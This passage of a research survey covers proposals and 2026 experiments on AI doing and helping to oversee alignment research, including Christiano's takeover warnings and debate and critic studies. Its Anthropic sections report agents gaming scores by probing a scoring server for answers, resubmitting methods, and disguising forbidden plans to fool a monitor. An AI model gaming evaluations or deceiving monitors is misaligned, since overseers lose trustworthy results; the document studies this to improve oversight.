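The guardrail is a better answer, because companies could use it without giving up their agents. Anthropic already has an AI monitor check its agents' actions before they take effect, so a more trustworthy monitor could replace that one. But Bengio says the guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it checks, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Someone would therefore have to train it on the same scale as the leading models.

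LawZero can't pay for a full-scale version itself. It started in June 2025 with $30 million, according to TRT World, or $40 million, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. It plans to demonstrate the method with open-source models and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to fund the full-scale version. A company that agreed would be paying for a second very large system, used partly to stop the first one from acting.

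Because the timing is uncertain, Bengio and his co-authors are working on short-term and long-term versions in parallel. In the short term, they would adapt an existing language model to explain and estimate risks. This could be ready before AI does most AI research, but the model would already have been trained to imitate people, which they want to avoid in the long run. The long-term version would require training a system from scratch with a new objective.

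The full version of the Scientist AI is unlikely to arrive first if companies keep to their schedules. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and in July 2026 the Scientist AI still lacked an algorithm for preparing its training data. However, Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio is increasingly confident that his approach can work within a reasonable time, although he recognises that most leading laboratories still favour agents.

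### Improving AI and people together

Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta accept a more active role for AI in research but want people to take part throughout. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), they propose that developers make AI better at doing research with people instead of building AI that improves itself without them.

The first goal of this "co-improvement" would be better AI research, and the collaboration could later extend to other subjects. The two researchers hope it will lead to "co-superintelligence", in which AI helps people gain abilities they don't have now. People and AI would also work together on safety by looking for new capabilities that make models safer, developing safety procedures, and writing the values and constraints for future models. AI could also help people find points of agreement and turn them into practical steps.

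The human share of the work can shrink even when a plan aims for collaboration. Suppose a project takes ten hours of a researcher's time and ten hours of her AI partner's, one after the other. If a better model does its part in one hour, the project takes 11 hours instead of 20, and her work takes up 91% of that time. The obvious way to speed it up further is to give the AI some of her tasks. Anthropic did much the same when it automated part of its code review.

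Weston and Foerster expect people to improve too, which could slow this process. A researcher who learns from her AI partner can take on harder questions and may still have something to contribute after the AI has taken over the routine work. But people take years to become experts, while companies release better models every few months.

Developers could counter the pressure by measuring what the person contributes and understands. For example, they could test whether she can explain and criticise the joint result without the AI, and reward the AI for helping her do this well. A developer that did so would probably work more slowly than a competitor that measured only output. Co-improvement therefore has the same weakness as the company plans that promise to keep people involved, because both are easiest to maintain while people are still useful.

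Timing is less of a problem, because researchers can start with the models they have. Some have already done so informally, such as the OpenAI researchers who developed ideas with Codex. Co-improvement could become common before AI does most AI research, but still disappear soon afterwards.

### Tools for better decisions

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, argued in 2025 for building AI tools that improve human forecasting, reasoning and coordination. Such tools could help the people who decide how fast to develop AI and which safety claims to believe, even if the tools did no alignment research. A forecasting tool might estimate how likely a safeguard is to fail. A reasoning tool might find the assumption behind two experts' disagreement, and a coordination tool might help rival companies draft a slowdown agreement that each can verify.

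These tools could be ready well before AI does most AI research, because developers can build early versions from existing models. But the tools would help only if executives and officials used them. A good forecast of disaster has little effect if the person who receives it is afraid of losing to a competitor. A better planning tool could also help a company that wants to race.

Knowing when to trust the advice is a harder problem. A forecasting tool can build a record of predicting thousands of elections, prices and product launches, but that record is weak evidence that it can predict whether a new kind of AI will turn against its developer. People may also trust the tool too much, as happened in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study. An honest predictor like the one Bengio proposes would be a better basis for these tools, but nobody has built one yet.

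### Mathematical explanations as a backup

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded and led by Paul Christiano, is working on a theory that people could turn to if present alignment methods fail. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, but he expects it to break down at some point, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. He has estimated a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods in general will fail before AI is broadly superhuman.

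ARC wants to explain mathematically why a neural network behaves as it does. Prime numbers illustrate what such an explanation could achieve. About 4.8% of numbers near one billion are prime. A computer can estimate this figure by testing random numbers, but mathematicians can predict it without testing any because they understand why primes become rarer among larger numbers. Researchers can also count how many maths problems a language model solves, but they can't yet predict the result by analysing the model's computations.

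In the abstract of his talk *Explaining computational phenomena* (2026), Christiano describes a precise version of the conjecture that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation. He also argues from the history of mathematics that there may be efficient ways to find these explanations. The supporting work so far is preliminary and concerns simple systems.

An explanation would help with alignment because it could show when a behaviour will stop. Suppose a model tells the truth in every test, and the explanation is that it does so whenever it believes it is in training. Researchers can then predict that it will lie later. ARC hopes to use such predictions in training, so that developers can correct a model's behaviour in situations that are new to it. Leike's warning about training on interpretability tools applies here too, so ARC would need explanations that stay reliable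 when used in training.

People would develop the theory, and computers would search for the explanations, much as training searches for a network that performs well. The explanation of a large model could be far too long for anyone to read, so people might not follow each step, but they would understand what makes an explanation good and why to trust predictions based on it. This understanding is less direct than the kind Anthropic seeks when it traces circuits, but people would not have to take an automated researcher's word for the result.

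Christiano thinks that good explanations very probably exist, but that finding one is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network it explains. BetaKit reports that he puts ARC's chance of success closer to 10% than 50%. The programme's main weakness is the gap between the simple systems ARC can study now and models with trillions of parameters.

By Christiano's estimate, the theory will probably not be ready before AI does most AI research. He responds that ARC is a backup and that people should do as much of the thinking as possible in advance. He expects that if present methods fail, researchers and officials will be too busy with immediate threats to start a theory from scratch.

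AI might also speed up ARC's work. Christiano said in a November lecture that AI had produced more progress in mathematics in October than the previous decade had, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Where the results are proofs that people can check, ARC could use AI with less risk than most alignment groups. Its researchers would still have to decide whether a theorem about explanations captures what they want to know about a real model.

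### Christiano's case for slowing down now

In three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and people would be as powerless to stop them as one person is against the US military. According to the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, he thought the chance of a takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped more careful development would make it much lower. He said that no model or historical comparison can supply a reliable number, so any estimate is a personal judgement.

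He expects events to move quickly because AI research could follow mathematics. According to BetaKit's report of the second lecture, he considers machine learning messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power, but he also thinks it attracts more attention and investment. He saw no evidence that progress would slow within four years. In a podcast interview the same month, he said there was a reasonable chance that AI would be much better than people at almost everything within a year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

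Christiano expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow, and will have to rely on AI to measure and review other AI. Mowshowitz reports that he wants developers to pause progress on the algorithms behind the most advanced models and concentrate on security and alignment until both are ready.

Christiano argues for slowing down now because developers may be unable to stop safely later. If a company built a very powerful system and then delayed its release, someone could steal the system or the methods used to build it. Christiano thinks the leading companies' security is too weak to prevent this, and he doubts that their risk assessments would reveal in time that something was going wrong. Slowing down early would give them time to fix these weaknesses before the point when they most need to stop.

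Carlsmith had argued that delay is worth more once AI can do a great deal of safety work. His view is compatible with Christiano's if an early slowdown makes a later one possible, but they lead to different choices if people can obtain only one short pause. Carlsmith's argument favours saving the pause until AI can use the extra time well, while Christiano's favours using it first for security, because a company that cannot protect its models may lose the later opportunity.

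His third lecture covered transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination, which overlap with the steps Amodei proposed in September. Christiano also sees risks in holding back while other companies and countries go ahead. A pause by ARC's supporters alone would gain its mathematicians little time, because the deadline depends on the fastest developers.

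## Experiments in which AI did alignment research

In 2026, researchers began to measure how much alignment research AI agents can do by themselves. Anthropic gave agents problems on which a computer could score every attempt, and the agents outscored the human researchers it compared them with. A Princeton-led group gave agents open research questions, which have no such score, and experts rejected both papers the agents wrote.

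### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Anthropic's first study, published in April, was about weak-to-strong generalization, a problem OpenAI's superalignment team worked on in 2023. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to teach Qwen3-4B-Base, a student model eight times as large, to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. OpenAI's student models had done poorly on a similar task.

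The researchers ran nine agents on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace but could read the others' findings on a shared forum and reuse their code. The researchers gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight, and the agents then chose their own ideas and experiments. The agents never saw the correct test answers. They sent their students' predictions to a remote server, which returned the performance gap recovered (PGR).

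Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, so their best student did almost as well as one trained on correct labels. The agents ran for a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked, which Wen and colleagues concede in effect turned the test set into a practice set. Part of the agents' improvement may therefore have come from fitting their methods to that particular test.

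Without the starting directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, and Anthropic reported that their final score was almost three times the human one, compared with more than four times with the directions. More detailed guidance made things worse. When the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, agents rushed from a plan to a full experiment without first testing the idea in a smaller one.

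The agents' best method also worked on two other tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 for checking maths answers and 0.47 for checking code. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but made results on code worse.

Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using its production training system. The score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that reached a PGR of only 0.78 on the original task. The headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* adds that the results "vanished in production". That is too strong, because Anthropic tried only one method and used a crude way of reading the larger model's preferences, which Wen and colleagues suspect was the problem. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the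 agents' methods fail on large models, though the study contains no evidence that they succeed.

### Why Anthropic wanted a score, and how agents gamed it

Anthropic deliberately chose a problem that is unusually easy to automate. It called weak-to-strong supervision a "crisp" task, meaning success is easy to verify, and said that most alignment problems are "fuzzier". Because a single score measures success, agents can try hundreds of ideas and keep the ones that work without anyone judging each idea on its merits. Anthropic thought trying so many ideas might make up for poor research taste. It also hoped to use any good general method the agents found to train agents for fuzzier work.

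The agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the maths task, one found that the most common answer was usually right, so it had the student pick that answer and ignore the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring server by submitting the same predictions twice, with only one answer changed, and comparing the scores. They did this for the five questions they were least sure of.

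None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, although they had worked hard to make the tests difficult to cheat. They disqualified the entries they caught. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low, about ten in hundreds of hours. Some of the shortcuts also worked on the harder questions that the researchers had set aside to test generalization, so testing on those questions would not have exposed them. Wen and colleagues recommend testing every method on entirely new datasets.

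The researchers could still follow the agents' work, and understanding and verifying a solution took them far less time than inventing one would have. This supports Leike's claim that checking research is easier than doing it, at least for research of this type. But they expect that to change if developers reward agents only for results. Science would then be "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing", or improving a score step by step. They suggest training agents to produce work that people can follow. Anthropic called research that people can no longer interpret "alien science".

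Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, described proposing research directions as the only meaningful human role in the study. But people also chose the problem, built the tests, removed shortcuts from the data and disqualified results obtained by cheating.

### Ten known faults

Anthropic's second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), was published in August and tested whether agents need people to suggest directions. It gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix, one at a time, in small, publicly downloadable models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included sycophancy, deception, privacy violations and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), and all ten already had public benchmarks.

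For each fault, four agents surveyed the research literature, and five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Before each attempt, an agent wrote a short paper explaining its method, and it could not revise the paper after seeing the results. AI monitors read the paper and the code and rejected plans that broke the rules, for example by copying answers from a stronger model. Training took about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the new model.

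The score for each benchmark was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

For each fault, the researchers combined results from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53%, but a geometric mean of zero. The agents therefore had to fix the fault in several settings.

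According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's result on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods the researchers selected for further testing kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The retrained models also did better in almost every automated audit with Petri, an open-source tool.

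These tests make it unlikely that the agents had merely fitted their methods to the benchmarks they could see. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducted and scored the Petri audits, so a blind spot common to Claude models could have affected both the fixes and the audits. When agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalize.

An appendix to the first posted version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, shows that the fixes lowered the models' scores for following instructions for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods passed the check for lost abilities because it used too few questions to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The later version drops "reliably" from its title and says that the fixes "largely" preserve general capability. Anthropic's public summary says less carefully that they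 worked "without degrading capabilities".

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose fixes for seven of the ten faults. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

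Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not see their ideas' scores and revise them. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck probably raised it somewhat. The scoring rule may also have hurt the human researchers more, since their ideas were untested and any idea that missed one benchmark scored zero. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for lost abilities.

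The headline figures for deception exaggerate the difference between the agents and human researchers. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the first figure is for the agents' best methods and the second is the average of six people's proposals. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that this proposal closed more than 60% of the gap. The two ideas were similar, since both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without pressure. The agents' main advantage here was probably that they could test and refine the idea.

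To test whether people could guide the agents, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from human ideas, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on such problems. But every run also began with a survey of published research, most of it presumably by people, and the agents stuck closely to it. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique. The result shows that one extra human idea added little, but it doesn't show that agents could have managed without human research.

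### Cheating and a larger model

An AI monitor searched the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full. They flagged 39 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it had imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewing monitor would approve it. None of the methods that the study reported as its best came from a flagged attempt.

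The true number may be higher. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because it could read the agents' reasoning, where Opus 4.8 still tends to mention its misbehaviour. Future models may not mention theirs. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score could tamper with the evaluation itself.

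The August study also revisited whether such methods work on commercial models. Claude Sonnet 5 had to find training data that would fix all ten faults in a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

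This result is better than the April trial's and closer to the plan of having each model align its successor. But Sonnet 5 got its score on the same kind of Petri audit on which it had spent 60 hours trying to improve the score, and the study measured only those ten faults. Anthropic says that the solution, with just over 2,000 training examples, was about 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, which also has to deal with faults outside the study, such as political bias. The researchers did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could undo them.

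### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two NeurIPS submissions by human researchers. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. At least one original author of each paper graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for the conference. One question, from the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them, which is fairly close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training examples.

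An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for computing power. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, doing all the engineering without human help. The original authors found its first hypotheses sensible and similar to their own early ideas, but they gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

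The agents gave up on good ideas too soon. For the personas paper, the agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring several methods but settled on one after five hours. On the other question, the agent tried a few detectors, failed, and argued that no detector of that type could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents relied on small or artificial datasets and left more than half of their model budget unspent.

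Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and noticed many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents that wrote the drafts responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, as they should have. This suggests that AI can recognise weak research better than it can repair it. But Kirgis and colleagues warn that a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate, since both papers deserved rejection.

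The researchers found no significant cheating. The agents tended to abandon attractive claims that their evidence did not support. In five cases a helper agent misreported or made up a result, and the main agent caught the error each time.

The study is small, and its graders were not neutral, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The agents also had far less time than the original researchers, who had worked for months. To check whether the software around the model had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own coding tool, and saw most of the same failures. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because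 the company had limited its abilities in AI research.

Feedback probably explains much of the difference from Anthropic's results. In the August study, an agent could train a model for half an hour and use the score to decide whether to continue. In the Princeton study, an agent had to decide what evidence would answer the question and when a failed test meant that the idea was wrong, and much alignment research requires such decisions.

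### Errors that reviewers would accept

The reviewers in the Princeton study could tell that the papers were bad. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about flawed research that reviewers would accept. Their argument does not assume that the agents sabotage anything. It starts from the ultimate purpose of automated alignment research, which is to estimate how likely the next model is to be safe.

That estimate is hard to check. Agents trained on flawed human judgement will learn its mistakes, and human reviewers are likely to miss those mistakes later.

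Human researchers make such errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and physicists abandoned the idea only after experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity undermined it. Scientists have usually corrected their errors because they could run another experiment, but in alignment the experiment that exposes an error may be the release of a dangerous model.

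Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find than human ones, partly because agents may eventually use arguments that no person can follow. Copies of the same model also share training data and tendencies, so errors in their papers are more likely to be correlated.

Reviewers might not notice such a connection even if they compared the papers in pairs. Suppose, in another invented example, that each of three papers has a 50% chance of being wrong, and that the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Any two of the papers are statistically independent, but all three are wrong 25% of the time, twice as often as three independent papers would be. A safety assessment that relied on hundreds of papers could contain many such hidden connections. An agent could simplify the evidence by picking out the few most important papers, but people would then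 have to trust its choice.

Bowkis and colleagues find problems with both of the main ways to train agents for such work. Developers could train an agent on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing better ones. But if the existing tests miss some kinds of dishonesty, the agent may learn nothing about those kinds. Developers also can't measure its success on the harder task unless they can judge that task. Alternatively, they could use scalable oversight to divide a hard judgement into easier ones. Some of the parts would still be matters of judgement, and current methods don't combine uncertain answers well when the answers depend on one another.

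This is an argument about future systems, and none of the three experiments tests it directly. The April study does show agents exploiting a measure in ways its designers had not foreseen. The researchers could spot those tricks because a model that ignores its teacher plainly isn't learning from it. They would have found it harder to notice an agent drawing an overconfident conclusion from genuine data.

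### What the experiments cover

The three experiments divided the work between people and AI in different ways.

| Part of the research | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People | People | People |
| Deciding how to measure success | People | People | Mostly agents |
| Proposing methods | Agents, from vague directions | Agents | Agents |
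| Running experiments | Agents | Agents | Agents |
| Looking for cheating | People | AI monitors | People |
| Judging the result | Automatic score | Automatic scores | Original authors |

Agents did well in the middle of this process, proposing methods and testing them. Chen and colleagues picked their ten faults partly because Bowkis and colleagues consider automation most dangerous where people have to judge the result. Benchmarks only partly avoid that danger, because people still have to decide which benchmarks represent a fault, and an agent will improve scores on whichever ones they choose.

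Some faults have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in earlier models for anyone to build one. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and a researcher who needs many such runs to observe a fault can't test hundreds of fixes. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

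None of the experiments required agents to find an unknown danger, decide which alignment problem matters most, develop an idea that nobody can test yet, or combine evidence to judge whether a new model was safe to use. Bowkis and colleagues place the April study at an early stage of automation, in which people invent the measures and agents improve the scores, whereas agents would also invent the measures at a later stage.

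Anthropic has published code for both of its studies, but no independent replication of either seems to have appeared by December 2026. *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that researchers never repeat some important safety results on the newest models. Second Look Research ran a fellowship in summer 2026 to replicate such results. The Princeton result also needs repeating, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues planned to run more papers with newer systems and better supporting software.

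Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that would test the argument about undetected errors more directly. One team would have an agent hide mistakes in a collection of research papers, and another team, with AI help, would try to find them. Because the first team would know where the mistakes were, the researchers could count how many the second team missed.

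## Experiments in which AI helped people judge AI output

Researchers have tested how well AI helps people review much easier material than safety papers, mostly single facts, short programs and questions with two possible answers. These tasks have known answers, so researchers can count how often people get them right.

### Fact-checking with an AI assistant

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked online workers with no special skill in fact-checking to judge whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. More careful raters had already established the right answer for each of the 1,918 sentences.

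The researchers also built an AI fact-checker. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual workers and 80.6% for a majority vote among them.

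People still did better than the AI where it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI scored 60.5% and the workers' majority vote scored 71.3%. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

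They then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were hard for it. One group of about 70 workers worked without the AI, and nine other groups of about the same size saw different parts of its output. A list of search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, helped most, raising individual accuracy to 73.3%. No other form of help produced a statistically significant improvement. The effect of each form depended on whether the AI's verdict was right, even when workers did not see that verdict.

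| What workers saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| The same, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts tended to follow them. This helped when the AI was right, but it was wrong on about four in ten of these sentences, and the losses cancelled out the gains. Showing only the verdict did no statistically significant harm. Adding either the reasoning or the confidence score made people trust the AI too much, even though the score was low on these sentences and the instructions warned that the AI could be wrong. Shah and colleagues had similarly predicted that a rater "spoon-fed" a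 persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Quotations let workers draw their own conclusions, and can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong one.

Another group saw two complete analyses, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one arguing that it was not. These workers did not trust the AI too much, but they did no better than unaided workers even when the AI was right. They had twice as much to read as anyone else and may have ignored the analyses. The AI also had no training in arguing both sides.

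In a further round, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from workers who had the quotations, and the combined accuracy of people and AI reached 91.3%. Part of that improvement may have come from practice, because workers from earlier rounds could take part again. In the last round, unaided workers scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first. Quotations no longer helped workers in that round, and seeing the full output with verdicts and confidence made them significantly less accurate. Shah and Farquhar write that such extra detail can reduce overall accuracy. It did so in the last round but made no significant difference overall in the main round.

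In the best combination, people checked only about 15% of the sentences. The study's figures imply that the AI made about 125 mistakes in the sentences it handled alone, roughly three-quarters of the mistakes that remained. The method depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong, because people never see the mistakes it is confident about. Nobody has shown that AI confidence is this reliable for hard-to-check alignment research.

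### A critic for code

OpenAI's superalignment team had already studied a simpler form of help, the critique tool. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to find errors in code from ChatGPT. They used the planted-flaw method that Leike had recommended. Paid programmers inserted subtle bugs, described each one, and tried to make sure that an AI critic missed it at least once in three attempts.

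Other programmers from the same pool, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code, typically spending about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the programmers did. The researchers thought this was mainly because people working alone made fewer comments. On naturally occurring errors, programmers who did not know who had written each review preferred CriticGPT's to a person's 63% of the time.

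The researchers also gave people the critic's comments to keep, edit, delete or add to. These teams of a person and the critic found about as many problems as the critic alone, and more than people alone. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic's, but more than those of unaided people. People contributed mainly by filtering out some of the critic's false alarms. They mostly kept or deleted its comments, and added their own less often.

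False alarms are hard to avoid because a critic that makes more claims reports more real bugs but also more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance but did not know which setting would be best for training, and they described the rate of invented bugs and trivial complaints as still quite high. A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time and may persuade her to reject good work.

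CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called flawless. In 24% of the cases where it flagged a problem, people agreed that the problem made the answer substantially worse. Second raters who checked "flawless" answers without a critique marked down only 6%. The comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favour, because the 24% figure covers only answers it had flagged and comes from people who had just read its critique.

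An appendix describes a more direct test of whether critics improve people's verdicts. Programmers had 20 minutes to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a difficult competition problem, with AI critiques of both but without running the code. The critiques did not help significantly. The test used an early critic and only one critique per solution, and the researchers suspected that finding the solutions had taken far more computation than criticising them. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people who find more flaws will also make better decisions. This matters for alignment reviewers, who will often have to choose between results that all look plausible.

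The programs in these tests were short, and both the critics and the models that wrote the code are now several generations old, so the study is better evidence of how people use a critic than of what a current critic can find.

### Debate before human and AI judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Each question had two possible answers, and each debater defended one. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, an arrangement researchers call consultancy.

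| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges also had a fairly good sense of when they were right. After debates in which they didn't question the debaters, they were at least 75% confident in their answers to 65% of the questions, and 94% of those answers were right. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. However, Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept only 21 as judges, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their answers.

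The debaters could quote from the story, and software told the judge which quotations were genuine. The researchers acknowledge that without this tool, a debater defending the wrong answer could have invented a different story. An argument about how a future model will behave has no source text for software to check. The debates were also limited to 900 words, which leaves little room for obfuscated arguments, in which nobody can locate the error and which concern Google DeepMind.

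*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine sets of questions, including mathematics, science and logic. All the judges were AI models, most of them weaker than the debaters. Debate beat a single adviser on every type of task. When only the debaters had read a source article, judges also did better with a debate than alone, but no better than when they were given the article. On most other tasks, where judge and debaters had the same information, debate gave weaker judges a small advantage or none over answering alone.

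People who judge a more capable AI will often lack its reasoning ability, not just access to a document it has read. The large gains in Khan's study may therefore be weak evidence about those cases. Kenton and colleagues remained hopeful, partly because their judges had no training in assessing debates.

The researchers also let the AI choose which answer to defend. Judges with a single AI adviser were as easily convinced when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one, so a developer who used their verdicts as rewards could reinforce the adviser's mistakes. Compared with these judges, judges of debates did slightly worse when the AI had chosen the right answer but much better when it had chosen the wrong one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a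 judge with a single adviser. A researcher who reads an AI's report and questions the AI about it is therefore using the weaker of the two methods.

Newer experiments with human judges partly confirm that debate helps. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser reduced it by 1.3%. People who already held mainstream beliefs gained the most. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. AI judges were less consistent. In one version of the test, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could have been chance. If people and models respond differently to debate, experiments that use models in place of people, as Kenton's did,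 may not accurately predict how much debate would help people.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results when they made the test more like ordinary use. They told participants that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. In the first experiment, 192 people answered questions outside their expertise. GPT-4 got 75% of these questions right. Half of the participants read AI arguments for both answers before talking to the model. The arguments helped when GPT-4 was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In the second experiment, people looked up GPT-4's claims online and became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

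Someone who accepted everything the model said would have scored 75% in the first experiment, which used GPT-4, but only 50% in Khan's consultancy test. A method of oversight has to beat this strategy to be worth using, and that gets harder as models improve. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people had done well by talking to a model, and concluded that the participants had probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model did not. They cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

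*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which studies debate as a way to label training data, cites a comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues. For a given difference in ability between the overseer and the supervised system, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but the success rate fell in every game as the supervised system became stronger.

### Can an AI that explains well also mislead well?

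Khan's experiments suggest that the effect of an AI's persuasiveness on judges' accuracy depends on whether the AI has an opponent. When the researchers made the AIs more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. In debates, persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent, but a single adviser benefited more from it when defending a wrong answer.

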